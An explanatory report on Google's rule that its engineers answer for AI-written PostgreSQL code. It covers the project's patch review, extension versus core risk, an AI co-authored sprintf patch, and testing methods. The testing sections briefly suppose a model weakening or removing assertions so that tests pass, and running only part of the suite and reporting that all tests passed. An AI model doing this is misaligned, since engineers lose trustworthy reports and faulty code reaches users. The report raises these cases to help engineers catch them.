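# Google's rule that engineers are accountable for AI-written PostgreSQL code

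## What Google said and how code gets into PostgreSQL

In May 2026 Sailesh Krishnamurthy, who runs database engineering at Google Cloud, told the technology news site The Register that Google encourages its database engineers to use AI coding tools "heavily". He said this includes their work on PostgreSQL, an open-source database that Google uses but does not own. The tools use large language models to draft or change code in response to written requests. Krishnamurthy said "the person who's done it" remains accountable for the code, whether the AI drafted all of it or only a little.

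Krishnamurthy described Google as wanting its engineers to use AI tools a lot, so the common summary that Google "allows" AI for PostgreSQL work is too weak. Mere permission would leave the choice of tool to the engineer and commit Google to very little. Engineers are expected to use AI for much of their work and to answer for all of it as if they had typed every line themselves. Most of the practical difficulty in the rule comes from having to do both.

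Krishnamurthy is in a position to know what Google expects. A month before the interview, he signed a company post written with Raj Pai, *What's new with Databases* (2026), as vice president of engineering for databases. But he gave the rule in a spoken answer, whereas a policy document would define its terms, state whom it covers and set out what happens when someone breaks it. Google has also published two posts about its PostgreSQL work. *Investing in the future of PostgreSQL* (Google, 2026), from March, lists its engineers' contributions, and *PostgreSQL community contribution updates* (Google, 2026), from July, is mostly about conferences. Neither contains a rule on AI-written code, meaning code that a language model drafted wholly or mostly. Google may have one elsewhere, such as in guidance for its own staff, but this report has to rely on the interview for the wording.

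### PostgreSQL and Google's interest in it

PostgreSQL is a database that stores data in tables and answers queries written in SQL. Anyone may read its source code, change it and build a business on it. The people who maintain it work for many companies, or for none, and publish it together as the PostgreSQL Global Development Group. Robert Haas, a long-standing PostgreSQL developer who works at the data company Databricks, notes in *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault* (2026) that the project's record of changes goes back more than 30 years and that the first code is a decade older. A new major version comes out each year. The latest, PostgreSQL 19, arrived in November 2026 with tools for reorganizing tables without downtime and for controlling how the database plans its queries, according to InfoQ's *PostgreSQL 19 Released with Online Table Repacking and Query Planning Controls* (2026).

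Google makes money from PostgreSQL by running it for customers through two services, Cloud SQL and AlloyDB. In its March post, Google called PostgreSQL a cornerstone of what it offers. AlloyDB is the more heavily modified of the two services. The technical survey *Managed Postgres Examined: Google AlloyDB for PostgreSQL* describes it as a forked engine, meaning Google's own modified copy of PostgreSQL's code, running on a storage system that Google built. In November 2026, Google launched a preview of AlloyDB Express, which is designed for developers and AI coding agents and can create a database in under two seconds, as Sugue (2026) reported in *Google launches AlloyDB Express for AI coding agents*.

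Google's customers therefore see faults in PostgreSQL as Google's faults. Google Research's page for Noah Misch, a PostgreSQL developer who used to work at Google, includes a talk abstract that describes one case. Cloud SQL customers were running into PostgreSQL bugs that corrupted their databases, rarely but reproducibly. Misch traced the bugs closely enough to write fixes and test cases, and the fixes went into core, the main source code that the PostgreSQL project maintains. Because Google sent the fixes to the project instead of patching only its own copy, it didn't have to reapply them to every later version, and other PostgreSQL users got them too.

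Code that a Google engineer writes only for AlloyDB stays within Google, and Google alone decides whether it is good enough. The same is largely true of an extension, an add-on that gives PostgreSQL new functions without changing core, if Google publishes it separately. Krishnamurthy's rule applies to the engineer in either case. But people outside the company must approve any change to core, and they have their own procedure.

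### From the mailing list to a release

Contributors email patches, which are proposed changes to the source code, to pgsql-hackers, the public mailing list where developers review and debate them. A small patch that meets an obvious need can go straight to the list. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Submitting a Patch* says that anything bigger should go there as an idea first, possibly before any code exists. It also says contributors should work out how users will meet the new feature and what its syntax will be, and be able to defend the technical decisions they feel strongly about. AI tools make it tempting to write the code first, since they can produce a working version before anyone has asked whether the project wants the feature.

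The PostgreSQL wiki's *So, you want to be a developer?* explains that developers must send a patch to pgsql-hackers before anyone will review it. Whoever sends it under their own name is the submitter. The submitter also enters the patch in a commitfest, a scheduled period in which the project works through waiting patches. A patch that nobody enters can get lost. The wiki's *Commitfest Checklist* includes a ready-made email telling newcomers who have skipped this step that a patch must be part of the next commitfest to get into PostgreSQL. A program called CFBot tests the entries automatically. Patches that aren't ready can go in a separate draft commitfest, which CFBot tests less often. The developers announced the draft commitfest in a thread archived on Hackorum as *Huge commitfest app update upcoming*.

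PostgreSQL patches are delayed far more often than they are rejected. *Commitfest PG20-1*, the first for the version due in 2027, ran through July 2026 and had 628 entries. By the project's count, 191 were committed, meaning the change was added to the official source code. Another 290 moved to the next commitfest, 52 were withdrawn, six were returned to their authors with feedback, and only three were rejected. The remaining 86 were still open, most of them waiting for a review. One of the open entries was a documentation patch that added 227 lines and removed 90. It had passed all ten automated checks, had two named reviewers and was marked "Ready for Committer", but the last email about it was seven months old.

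Anyone may review a PostgreSQL patch. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Reviewing a Patch* says that a person who can apply the patch and use the new feature is qualified to start. Reviewers save committers work by catching the simple problems, but they don't have to guarantee the quality of the whole patch. A committer, one of the few dozen people who can add changes to the official source code, then reviews the patch separately before it goes in. Committers also check one another's work. People who know the code well have limited attention to give, and AI does not obviously relieve that shortage. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (2026), by Lee Boonstra, an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, describes the same shortage inside the company. Reviewing and integrating software became the bottleneck there once AI had made writing it very fast. For patches to PostgreSQL core, people whom Google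 does not pay do much of the reviewing.

Once satisfied, the committer adds the patch to master, the newest version of the code. The project's log shows the committer in both the "Author" and "Committer" fields, which can mislead outsiders. The commit message generally names the person who wrote the patch, and may also name reviewers and others who helped. According to PostgreSQL's page on its committers, many patches are the work of several people by the time they are committed. Haas has tried to identify the main author of each one. In *Who Contributed to PostgreSQL Development in 2025?* (2026), he counted 266 people who were the principal author of at least one commit that year, 26 of whom accounted for 66% of the new lines of code. He warns each year that this method misses a lot of important work.

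After a feature is committed, it still has to go through a feature freeze and beta testing before it is released. The last commitfest of the cycle begins in March, and the feature freeze is on April 8, after which no new features may enter that year's release. Developers then focus on finding and fixing bugs, and publish beta versions for users to test. Haas writes that for the past decade the finished release has come out between mid-September and mid-October, but in 2026 it was delayed to November. Committers can also revert a change, which means removing it after it has been committed. Reverting a large feature just after the freeze is not especially rare, but in 2026 they reverted three between August 27 and September 15, very late in the beta period. Haas attributes both the delay and the late reverts to language models, mainly because people across the internet were using them to find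 and report PostgreSQL bugs faster than the committers could comfortably fix them.

Nor does the work stop at the release. The project does not add features to versions that are already out, but it does repair them. To back-patch a fix is to apply it to an older version, or to the release in preparation, as well as to master. Each release has its own branch, a separate line of the code, so one bug can mean several commits. Haas counted commits between April 8 and September 25 in two successive years:

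| Where the commits went | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 1,037 | 1,443 |
| Branch of the release in preparation | 724 | 1,169 |
| Branch of the previous release | 248 | 433 |

The number of commits that went only into master (the first row minus the second) fell slightly, from 313 to 274. All the growth was in back-patching, which rose by more than 60% for the coming release and by more than 74% for the one before it. Haas thinks the committers made about as many mistakes as in earlier years, but language models exposed many more of them.

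A feature that went into master in July 2026 belongs to PostgreSQL 20, which will reach users in September or October 2027 if the usual schedule holds. Well over a year can pass before the code runs real workloads, and bugs may turn up for years after that. By then the engineer who submitted it may have forgotten the details or moved to another team or company.

### Who has to approve a Google patch

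If Google employed a committer, one Google engineer could in principle approve another's patch and commit it to PostgreSQL. Google did employ one, Misch, until around the start of 2026. Hackorum's page on Misch still showed a google.com address in January. Microsoft welcomed Misch to its own PostgreSQL team in a post about that year's PGConf India, some time before Krishnamurthy's interview.

Google still seems to have no PostgreSQL committer. PostgreSQL's contributor page, as of December 4, 2026, lists employers but doesn't mark who is a committer. The wiki's page on the PGConf.dev 2026 Committers Meeting names 33 people, present or absent. Two of them, Dave Page and Jonathan Katz, belong to the project's steering group and are not listed as having commit access on the wiki's *Committers* page. That leaves 31, the same number as in a set of 2025 slides on Speaker Deck. Nine of the 31 work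 for Microsoft, seven for Amazon and five for EDB, a company that specializes in PostgreSQL. The other ten are spread across database firms, Apple, NTT Data and a few more. None lists Google as an employer, though Dean Rasheed lists no employer.

PostgreSQL's contributor page lists Hannu Krosing and Matt Cornillon with google.com addresses. It also lists Dilip Kumar, whom Google names as one of its contributors, with a private address. All three are in the lower of two tiers that honor sustained work on the project under PostgreSQL's *Recognized Contributors Policy*. This recognition does not give them the right to commit code.

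According to public records, every patch Google sends to PostgreSQL core needs approval from someone who works elsewhere. More than half of the possible approvers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell PostgreSQL services that compete with Google's. This doesn't necessarily mean Google's patches are treated unfairly, and in its July post Google thanked the committers for their collaboration. But committers may still not accept a Google engineer's AI-written code, even if the engineer's manager is entirely happy with it.

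The arrangement will not change quickly either, because the existing committers vote on new ones about once a year. They look for several years of substantial contributions, a record of helping other people with their patches, responsibility for some part of the code, and work that needs very little correction before it is committed. In April 2026 they considered candidates and added nobody. At the PGConf.dev meeting, Misch raised the concern that the project was passing over qualified people. The committers also discussed AI there and planned to collect opinions and choose a policy. The project therefore still had no AI policy of its own when Google's engineers were already being encouraged to use AI tools heavily.

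### What accountability means

"The person who's done it" is easy to apply when one engineer writes a patch alone, but harder when a model has drafted the code, a reviewer has suggested a better approach and a committer has rewritten part of it before adding it. The most workable reading is that the phrase means the submitter, the engineer who asked the model for the code, decided it was good enough and sent it to pgsql-hackers under her own name. Committers also have responsibilities to the project, but Google can't assign or remove those, and its rule determines only whom Google holds accountable.

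The engineer accountable for a piece of code is the named person who must explain it, defend it, repair it and bear the consequences if it is bad. Somebody is likely to test each of these four duties at some point in the procedure.

The first is whether the engineer can explain the code. Reviewers on the mailing list will ask why the patch takes one approach over another and what happens in unusual cases. She should be able to answer from her own understanding. If she pastes in the model's reply instead, she shows only that the model can produce an answer, and she will not notice if it is wrong.

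The second test is whether the engineer has the right to submit the code. The PostgreSQL project gives its source code away for others to use, so contributors need to be sure that what they submit is theirs, or their employer's, to give. This is less obvious with AI-written code, because the engineer did not write it and may not know what it resembles, which testing cannot reveal.

A submitter without commit access cannot repair PostgreSQL by herself. She can answer the bug report, find the cause and send the list a fix that also works on the older branches, or she can concede that the committers should revert the change. Given PostgreSQL's release calendar, her promise to be accountable has to last for years, and it may not hold if it depends on her staying in one job. Even people at the top of the project change employers, as Misch did when he moved from Google to Microsoft.

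No model can meet the last test, bearing the consequences, however good it becomes at the others. It can draft an explanation and often a repair, but it has no job or standing on the mailing list to lose. The committers cannot discipline a Google engineer, but they can read her next patch with more suspicion or leave it waiting with the hundreds of others. Google can reward or penalize her at work, regardless of what the committers think.

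Accountability in this sense overlaps with authorship, legal liability and blame, and is easily confused with them. Suppose a Google engineer asks a model to fix a rare deadlock, a state in which two operations wait for each other forever. The model writes the whole fix. The engineer studies it, tests it thoroughly and submits it, and a committer adds it to core. A year later, the fix turns out to damage an index on one uncommon type of machine. The model wrote the code, the commit message credits the engineer, and the log's "Author" field shows the committer, so any of the three could be called the author. Whether a customer who lost data can recover money depends on licenses, contracts and courts, and the liable party might be Google, another vendor or nobody. The engineer may deserve no blame if no reasonable test would have caught the fault. She is still accountable, which means she has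 to answer the bug report, explain the code and submit a repair for a committer to review.

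## Choosing which PostgreSQL work to give to AI

The tasks an engineer gives to AI determine much of what she will have to answer for. In the May interview, Krishnamurthy said the best case for AI is building a well-understood academic idea as an extension, where a mistake can do only limited damage.

A well-understood idea is easier to check because researchers have already worked out how it should behave. Krishnamurthy made a similar point about AI-written SQL a month later. As Anderson (2026) reports in *The new database world according to Google*, the way to verify it is to maintain a set of representative questions with known correct answers and keep adjusting the system until it gets all of them right. A published algorithm often comes with material for such a set. With a new design, the engineer has to decide what counts as correct before she can check the model's code.

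Building the idea as an extension follows an old practice in PostgreSQL development. According to *Looking Back at Postgres* (2019), extensibility was central to the original design, so people could try many ideas and keep the strong ones. Some ideas later moved into core, including autovacuum, which cleans up obsolete rows automatically. It began as an extension in 2003 and became a built-in feature in 2005, according to the survey of database extensions in *Anarchy in the Database* (Kim, Slot and colleagues, 2025).

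### How extensions work

The simplest extensions contain only SQL. According to PostgreSQL's *Packaging Related Objects into an Extension*, the developer writes a script that creates functions, data types and other objects, and a control file that lists a few basic properties. `CREATE EXTENSION` loads the objects into a database, and `DROP EXTENSION` removes them all at once.

Other extensions add a library of compiled C code, which the server loads into its own process when someone first calls one of the library's functions. C extensions can use almost all the internal functions that core PostgreSQL uses, according to the PostgreSQL wiki's *PostgreSQL server extension points*.

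An extension can also use a hook to change how PostgreSQL itself works. A hook is a variable that the server checks at a particular point. If an extension has stored the address of its own function there, PostgreSQL calls that function instead of the standard one. One hook lets an extension take over the planner, which decides how to carry out each query. Kim and colleagues counted 34 hooks in 2024. When two extensions use the same hook, the second should save the address of the first one's function and call that function too, but PostgreSQL doesn't enforce this.

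Hooks make an extension harder to remove. The *PostgreSQL Extension Primer*, a guide for developers of the hook-based extension ProvSQL, explains that any extension installing a global hook must load when the server starts. PostgreSQL cannot unload a library from a running process, so `DROP EXTENSION` removes the SQL objects but leaves the hook's code running until an administrator removes the library from the startup settings and restarts the server.

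### How well an extension contains a mistake

Mistakes in an extension written only in SQL usually do limited damage because the database's ordinary permission checks apply, though the extension can still return wrong answers or delete rows. Mistakes in C code are harder to contain. Kim and colleagues rated six database systems on how well they isolate extensions, and PostgreSQL was the only one to get "None".

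PostgreSQL gives each session its own process, but the processes share memory. Tom Lane explained in *Re: postgres process got stuck in "notify interrupt waiting" status* (2012) that when one dies unexpectedly, the main process can no longer rely on the contents of that memory. The dead process may have held a lock that nothing can now release. The main process therefore kills all the other sessions and starts crash recovery.

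A user once asked about the worst case for a C extension that only one application would use. Laurenz Albe, in *Re: Postgresql C extension and SIGSEGV* (2015), replied that a crash would disconnect every client, and nobody could reconnect until recovery finished. The risk extended beyond that application's database, since a C function could even delete the server's files. Albe advised using only trusted C functions, after code review and good testing.

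It can be hard to tell whose mistake caused a crash. An August 2026 bug report, *PostgreSQL 18.4 backend SIGSEGV in pgstat_gc_entry_refs() after caught DSM attach error*, concerns powa, an extension that records performance statistics. Its background process kept running after a shared memory error but crashed 31 and a half hours later, and PostgreSQL then ended every other server process. The crash happened in PostgreSQL's own statistics code, so powa's developers may have done nothing wrong. An engineer accountable for an extension may still have to trace such a fault through PostgreSQL code she never worked on.

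Corrupted data is worse, because restarting the server does not repair it. PostgreSQL often passes a C function a pointer to a value instead of a copy. PostgreSQL's *C-Language Functions* contains a warning never to modify such a value, because it may be in memory that holds a page from disk. One careless line can therefore damage a stored row while the function returns the right answer, so a test that checks only the answer would pass.

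Extensions can also break each other. Kim and colleagues installed every possible pair of 96 extensions, in both orders. For each pair, they ran the extensions' own tests and then a general check that the database still worked. Of these pairs, 16.8% failed. (The paper's abstract calls this the share of extensions with at least one conflict, but the experiment counted pairs.) Some failures came from fragile tests that broke on harmless changes in output. Others were serious, such as a pair that crashed the server when memory ran out and another extension that could make the server hang. Extensions that only added functions failed in 10.7% of their pairings on average, compared with 22.2% for those that added functions and also did something else. This is a correlation, but it fits with how hooks work.

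Extensions do spare core's maintainers most of the burden, since no committer has to approve or maintain them. In *BUG #17991* (2023), a server refused to start after a user added an extension to its startup settings. Albe told the user to complain to the maintainers of the auditing extension pgaudit if the problem persisted. Another developer then found that the fault must lie in a different module. In a February 2026 thread, *Crash related to Shared Memory*, the PostgreSQL developer Tomas Vondra helped diagnose crashes at a company that was building its own extension and had also modified PostgreSQL's source code. Core's developers had no duty to maintain any of this code, but it still took some of their time.

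Krishnamurthy's advice is therefore most sound for extensions written in SQL, or with a few simple C functions and no hooks. An extension that takes over the planner can do about as much harm as a core patch, but only to people who install it.

### Why mistakes in core can last longer

Everyone who runs PostgreSQL runs its core code. The core mistakes that are hardest to repair are in the code that decides how PostgreSQL stores data. This includes code for the on-disk format (how data is arranged in files), the system catalogs (the tables in which PostgreSQL records its tables, columns and functions) and the write-ahead log. PostgreSQL writes each change to this log before changing the data files, so that it can replay the log after a crash or on a replica, a running copy of the database.

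PostgreSQL's developers fix released versions through minor releases, which normally come out every quarter. According to PostgreSQL's upgrade instructions, users install a minor release by stopping the server, replacing the program files and restarting the server. The data stays in place, and the instructions say that a minor release never changes the internal storage format. Packt's *Upgrading minor releases* says that some files can change, although the developers put great effort into keeping file formats the same.

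Suppose a new feature stores dates in a flawed layout, and someone notices a year after release. Changing the layout would stop the repaired program from reading existing files, so the full repair probably has to wait for the next major version, when users can convert their data. Installing new program files also doesn't change the old catalog entries in existing databases. PostgreSQL's versioning policy limits minor releases to fixes for common bugs, security holes and data corruption, and to other fixes with little risk. According to the PostgreSQL company CYBERTEC, when the right fix is invasive, the developers apply it to the development branch and put a "band aid" on the stable versions.

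The committers can revert a bad feature before a release, as they did in 2026, but removing it afterward could leave users with data they cannot read.

Some changes to core are less risky than some extensions. Making an error message in core clearer doesn't affect stored data, and a committer can correct the message at any time. An extension that defines a new data type, however, may leave years of customers' data in its own layout. Before giving a task to a model, the engineer should ask whether the code will write data that has to last longer than the code itself.

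### What Google's engineers have contributed

Google has published little that resembles Krishnamurthy's best case. Its March post covers its work from July to December 2025, nearly all of it in core PostgreSQL.

Google's engineers reviewed the two most prominent features. Both concern logical replication, in which one database sends its changes to another. The first detects conflicts, such as two databases changing the same row. The second copies sequences, the counters that generate ID numbers, which administrators previously had to synchronize by hand when moving to a new server. Google credits Kumar with reviewing the code and design of both but doesn't claim that its engineers wrote either.

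They mostly wrote bug fixes. Kumar wrote two that made upgrades to newer versions more reliable and one for a deadlock, and co-wrote two more. Kumar and another Google engineer, Nitin Motiani, worked as author and reviewer on a fix to pgstattuple, an extension for inspecting storage. Google says a third group of its engineers proposed the initial fix for upgrades that could take days in databases with huge numbers of large objects, and pushed the problem to a resolution. This wording leaves open who wrote the final code.

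Two of these fixes show why "core" is too broad a category for choosing AI work. One fixed a deadlock in the command that deletes a subscription, the receiving end of logical replication. The command locked a catalog and then connected to the sending database. If that database was new and on the same server, the connection needed the locked catalog, so the command waited for itself forever. An engineer can reproduce this deadlock and check whether a fix ends it. The other fix changed two functions that help make sure log records reach the disk. In rare cases they used different criteria to decide what to do, which posed a risk for future features. There is no present failure to reproduce, so the engineer depends much more on understanding the code. The deadlock looks like the better job for a model, though both fixes are in core.

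Google does not say whether its engineers used AI for any of this work. Its July post mentions AI only as a subject of conference talks, and describes further core work, including a design for an experimental feature, global indexes. The list of contributions also ends five months before Krishnamurthy's interview and leaves out code written only for AlloyDB. The list can't show whether Google's engineers follow the advice, but most of their public work is the kind where the advice is hard to follow.

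### Whether the model already knows PostgreSQL

One argument for using AI on core anyway is that models handle PostgreSQL well because its public code was in their training data. The source code, decades of changes to it and the developers' debates about those changes are all online. A model trained on public text has probably seen much of this, and nothing of AlloyDB's private engine.

The large number of AI-found bugs that delayed PostgreSQL 19 supports the first half of the claim, since it shows that models can work with PostgreSQL's core code. But finding bugs is different from designing features, and we can't tell from these results how much the training data contributed.

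Evidence from private code suggests that whether an AI saw the code in training may matter less than the claim implies. In April 2026, Addy Osmani of Google, whom Willison quotes on his blog, wrote that more than 40,000 of the company's software engineers were using AI agents for coding every week. Much of Google's code has never been public, and Boonstra reports that AI made writing software there very fast. This evidence is weakened by the fact that Google's engineers have their own versions of AI tools, as Osmani also mentions, and these may have been trained on the private code. Still, an agent can read the files it is given, even if they weren't in its training data.

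Old code in the training data can also mislead a model. PostgreSQL does not promise to keep its internal interfaces the same between major versions. Kim and colleagues found that the inputs to one widely used hook changed four times in a decade, and that 153 of 441 extensions had separate code for different versions. A model may have learned several forms of the same call, each correct for some version. A compiler will catch the wrong number of inputs, but it may miss a changed assumption about what the server has already locked or checked.

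Public extensions are not always good examples to copy, either. Kim and colleagues found code copied from PostgreSQL in 73 of the 441 extensions, often because an extension couldn't call the core function it needed. In pg_ivm, which keeps stored query results up to date, more than three quarters of the code was copied. Citus, another extension, had 44 reported issues related to copied functions. An AI model could create the same problem by reproducing a core function from its training data, and the engineer might not recognize it as a copy.

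Lane has argued that a description of the planner hook's inputs alone would be of little use, because doing anything useful with the hook requires an extensive understanding of the planner, which means reading the source. The engineer also needs that understanding to explain the code. A model familiar with PostgreSQL will probably produce a plausible first draft, but she still needs to read the source.

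### One index built two ways

Suppose a Google engineer asks a model to write an index based on a Bloom filter. This work is well known, since computer scientists have studied Bloom filters since 1970 and PostgreSQL already ships an extension that provides such an index.

For each row, the index keeps a short string of bits, all starting at 0. A formula turns each value in the row into a few positions in the string, and the index sets the bits there to 1. To search for a value, PostgreSQL works out its positions and skips any row where one of those bits is still 0. If all of them are 1, the row may match, or other values may have set the same bits, so PostgreSQL checks the row itself. A false match therefore only adds a little time, but a missed match gives the user a wrong answer.

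The engineer can use theory to predict how often the index should produce a false match. With *m* bits per row, *n* values and *k* bits per value, the chance is about (1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^(*kn*))^*k*. For 80 bits, six values and two bits per value, that is about 2%. If she searches a million rows for a value that none of them contains, the index should produce roughly 20,000 false matches. If it produces 200,000, she knows something is wrong without having to trust the model's explanation. She can also run the same searches with and without the index, and any difference in the results is a bug.

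As an extension, the index can use generic WAL, a PostgreSQL facility that records an extension's changes in the write-ahead log. PostgreSQL replays those changes during recovery, when the extension cannot run its own code. A bug could still put the wrong bits in the index, and PostgreSQL would then restore them after a crash. But the user can drop the index, and searches will go back to reading the table, which still holds the data.

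In a core patch, the engineer might define her own log records to save space and write the code to replay them. That code would run during crash recovery and on replicas, so a fault in it could stop a crashed server from restarting. She would also have to persuade a committer that every copy of PostgreSQL should include the index.

| What she must answer for | As an extension | As a core patch |
|---|---|---|
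| Approval | Google's, if Google publishes it | A committer's |
| A crash in ordinary use | Every session restarts | Every session restarts |
| A crash during recovery | Her code does not run then | Her replay code could keep the server down |
| A flawed storage layout | She can issue a new version and ask users to rebuild the index | A new layout probably waits for the next major version |
| Changes to PostgreSQL's internals | She must adapt the extension | Whoever changes core normally adapts her code too |

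The last row is a reason to put the index in core. Someone has to recompile the extension for every major version, and often rewrite parts of it, for as long as anyone uses it. If the engineer changes jobs, Google has to find someone else to do that work, whereas other PostgreSQL developers can maintain an index in core.

An engineer can also start with an extension and propose the feature for core once people have used it. By then, she would have users' bug reports to learn from as well as the model's tests. Before PostgreSQL 19 added its own tools for what InfoQ calls online table repacking, extensions such as pg_repack could already reorganize tables that were in use.

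## Checking AI-written code before submitting it

If the engineer proposes her Bloom filter index for core, other people will have to read it, so she should find as many of its faults as she can beforehand. Comparing the number of false matches with the formula is a useful check, but the number could match even if the code takes a lock too late, shows a user someone else's data or fails during crash recovery. No single check covers all of these. She should read the code first, because she may find that the whole design is wrong before she spends time testing it.

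### Reading every line

The engineer should read the entire patch, including the comments, documentation and tests. Then she should close her conversation with the model and write out from memory how the code works: what it stores, which locks it takes and in what order, what happens if the user cancels halfway through, and why a simpler design wouldn't do. If she gets stuck, or the code doesn't do what she wrote, either she has misunderstood it or the model has made a mistake.

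The engineer has to check the code without the model's help. A model's explanation describes what the code is supposed to do, and someone who has just read it tends to see that behavior in the code even if it isn't there. Suppose that, according to a comment in the index code, the calling function already holds the lock on a page. This may be true of three callers but not of a fourth, in a file that the patch doesn't touch. She will find the fourth only if she looks up the callers herself.

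Careful reading can reveal unnecessary code, duplicates of existing PostgreSQL functions, and designs that fit badly with the rest of the system. People are much worse at spotting errors that depend on exact timing or on one unusual value among millions. Tests are better at finding those errors but can miss a flaw that is obvious to a reader, as a short patch from March 2026 shows.

### The sprintf() patch

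On March 24, 2026, Thiago Caserta sent pgsql-hackers a patch called *Replace sprintf() with snprintf() in libpq for safety*. Many programs use libpq, a C library, to connect to PostgreSQL. A tag in the patch listed Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author.

`sprintf()` and `snprintf()` both fill in a text template and store the result in a buffer, a block of memory that the program has reserved. `sprintf()` writes the whole text even if it is longer than the buffer, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. This can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it. `snprintf()` also takes a size limit and cuts off any text that would exceed it, so it prevents an overflow only if the limit is no larger than the buffer.

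The patch changed seven calls in five files. Caserta wrote that the existing buffers were already the right size and that the change was an additional safety net. In five of the calls, the limit is either the size of a fixed array or a buffer size that the calling function supplies, so those changes add some protection. In the other two, the patch calculates the limit from the text.

One of these two calls builds a name for Windows authentication by joining a service name, a slash and a host name. Without its error handling, and with shorter variable names, the original code was:

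```c
target = malloc(strlen(service) + strlen(host) + 2);
sprintf(target, "%s/%s", service, host);
```

`malloc()` reserves the memory, and `strlen()` counts the characters in a string. The extra 2 is for the slash and for the zero byte that marks the end of a string in C. For the service "postgres" and the host "db.example.com", the sum is 8 + 14 + 2 = 24 bytes, which is exactly enough. The patch replaced the call to `sprintf()` with this:

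```c
snprintf(target, strlen(service) + strlen(host) + 2,
         "%s/%s", service, host);
```

The new `snprintf()` call sets its limit by repeating the sum that the program has just used to reserve the memory. If someone later edits the `malloc()` line by mistake so that it reserves only 20 bytes, the limit will still be 24, and `snprintf()` will write four bytes past the end, just as `sprintf()` would have. The new limit would help if someone made the template longer, say by adding a port number, and forgot to reserve more memory. Even then, the program would carry on with a truncated name, because the patch ignores the return value that shows whether the text fit. Anyone who changes the length on purpose now has to do it in two places.

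Álvaro Herrera, a PostgreSQL committer who works at EDB, replied two days later. He called the patch "quite dumb", pointed to the duplicated `strlen()` and doubted that the patch provided the promised safety net. He asked whether the project wanted patches from tools that "make the most obvious code worse than before", and said he was scared of what they would do to moderately complex code. He also objected to a tag that credited a company's language model as an author. He suspected the credit was unnecessary, since he thought a US court had already denied copyright to language models.

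David Johnston, another participant on the list, agreed about the tag. He compared the submitter to a book's author, who takes all the blame for its mistakes and deserves credit for what is good. Ideally, he wrote, submitters have confirmed that they think the code is good, since they expect others to do the same. This is close to the rule Krishnamurthy described two months later, though Johnston was talking about a submitter's reputation, not a job. He suggested treating the patch as a chance to teach, just as if Caserta had claimed to have written it all without AI. But he thought reviewers could reject a hasty patch just as quickly. Three weeks after Caserta's email, nobody had added anything to the thread.

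The patch is weak evidence that AI writes worse code than people do, because programmers were sending similar patches long before language models. In 2012, Dake's *Use safer snprintf rather then sprintf in scp_recv()* made the same replacement in another project, libssh2, although Dake admitted that the buffer was long enough. That change also deleted a comment explaining why `sprintf()` was fine there. When Haibo Yan proposed *Fix potential overflow risks from wcscpy and sprintf* to PostgreSQL in 2025, the developer Peter Eisentraut asked for an explanation of the problem in each case.

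An engineer who had asked that about each of Caserta's seven calls would probably have noticed the repeated sum. She could then have stored the length in a variable and used it both to reserve the memory and to set the limit. She could also have used a string library that reserves the memory itself. Lane cleaned up two functions this way years earlier in *Avoid use of sprintf/snprintf in describe.c*, with a library that most of the surrounding code already used.

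No ordinary test would have exposed the repeated sum, because the old and new calls produce the same text from the same names. Three of the seven calls are in code that PostgreSQL compiles only on Windows, so an engineer's tests on Linux wouldn't run them. Caserta reported that the patch applied cleanly and had no whitespace problems, but didn't mention any tests. Holappa did report test results for a similar patch in *Sprintf() patch against current CVS tree* (2002), saying it passed all 89 of PostgreSQL's regression tests.

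### Regression, isolation and TAP tests

PostgreSQL's regression tests run SQL scripts and compare the output with files of expected output. The engineer can put her searches, with and without the Bloom filter index, into such a script. These tests are good at catching wrong answers and accidental changes to existing features.

Tests are less reliable when a model has written both the tests and the feature. Developers often create the file of expected output by running the new code and saving the result. If a new index misses a row, the saved file will be missing that row too, and the test will pass until someone fixes the bug. The engineer should work out the correct answers before running the code. She should also break the code on purpose, for example by making the index skip one bit, and confirm that a test fails.

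Isolation tests run several database sessions and control the order of their statements. One session might insert a row while another searches the index and a third deletes old rows. This can reveal deadlocks and cases where one session reads another's unfinished work. But each test covers only the orders its author chose, and it normally can't stop a session in the middle of a statement. If PostgreSQL developers already suspect where the trouble is, they can add an injection point to pause the server there.

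TAP tests, named after the Test Anything Protocol, are Perl scripts that can start, stop and crash whole servers. The engineer needs one that inserts rows, kills the server, restarts it and searches the index again. `make check` runs only the main regression tests. `make check-world` runs many more, including the TAP tests if she turned them on when she built PostgreSQL. A model may run only `make check` and accurately report that all the tests passed, so she should look at the command and its output herself.

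### Assertions and memory checkers

The engineer should run the same tests on a build of PostgreSQL with assertions turned on, to catch code that gives the right answer but does something dangerous internally. An assertion is a condition that a developer believes must be true at some point in the code, such as "this process holds the lock on this page". If the condition is false, the server stops immediately and shows where. Ordinary builds leave assertions out to avoid the extra work of checking them.

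An assertion can catch only a mistake that someone anticipated. If a model added assertions, the engineer should check whether they express real requirements or merely repeat what the code just did. She should also look for any assertions the model removed or weakened to make a test pass.

Memory checkers such as Valgrind and AddressSanitizer can detect when a running program reads memory it has already freed or writes past the end of a buffer, even if nothing crashes. These errors are harder to detect in PostgreSQL because it usually takes memory from the operating system in large blocks and divides them up itself. A write past the end of one piece may land in another piece of the same block, where it looks like a valid write. PostgreSQL therefore has a build option that gives Valgrind the boundaries of these pieces.

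These tools detect only errors that happen during a test. If an overflow occurs only with a very long host name, a memory checker won't find it unless a test uses one. Static analysis examines the source code without running it, so it can find errors on paths that no test reaches, but it also raises false alarms. In August 2026, Maria Sivirilova used a static analyzer to find a real overflow in PostgreSQL's code for reading dates in C programs. Her patch, *Fix heap-buffer-overflow in PGTYPEStimestamp_defmt_scan()*, came with an explanation of how the overflow happened, and she posted test output from the repaired code. The developer Zsolt Parragi thought the fix looked good but found problems in the new test.

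### Permissions, replication and upgrades

A patch can work on the engineer's machine because she is the administrator, has only one server and started with an empty database. Customers have ordinary users, replicas and years of old data. PostgreSQL's existing tests cover many of these situations, but they can't cover every new feature. She has to work out how her change could affect each situation and write the missing tests.

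| Situation | What she can try | A mistake this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Have an ordinary user build an index that calls the user's own function, then rebuild the index as administrator | The function runs with the administrator's powers |
| Replication | Turn on the setting that makes a replica compare each page it rebuilds with the original | The log record leaves out part of a change |
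| Upgrades | Create unusual tables and indexes in an old version, upgrade, and compare the contents | The new version can't read the old layout, or a setting disappears |

PostgreSQL switches to the table owner's rights before running such functions, and any new maintenance command has to do the same. If a model leaves out that switch, the permissions mistake is easy to miss because the rebuilt index would still be correct and any test that checks only the index would pass.

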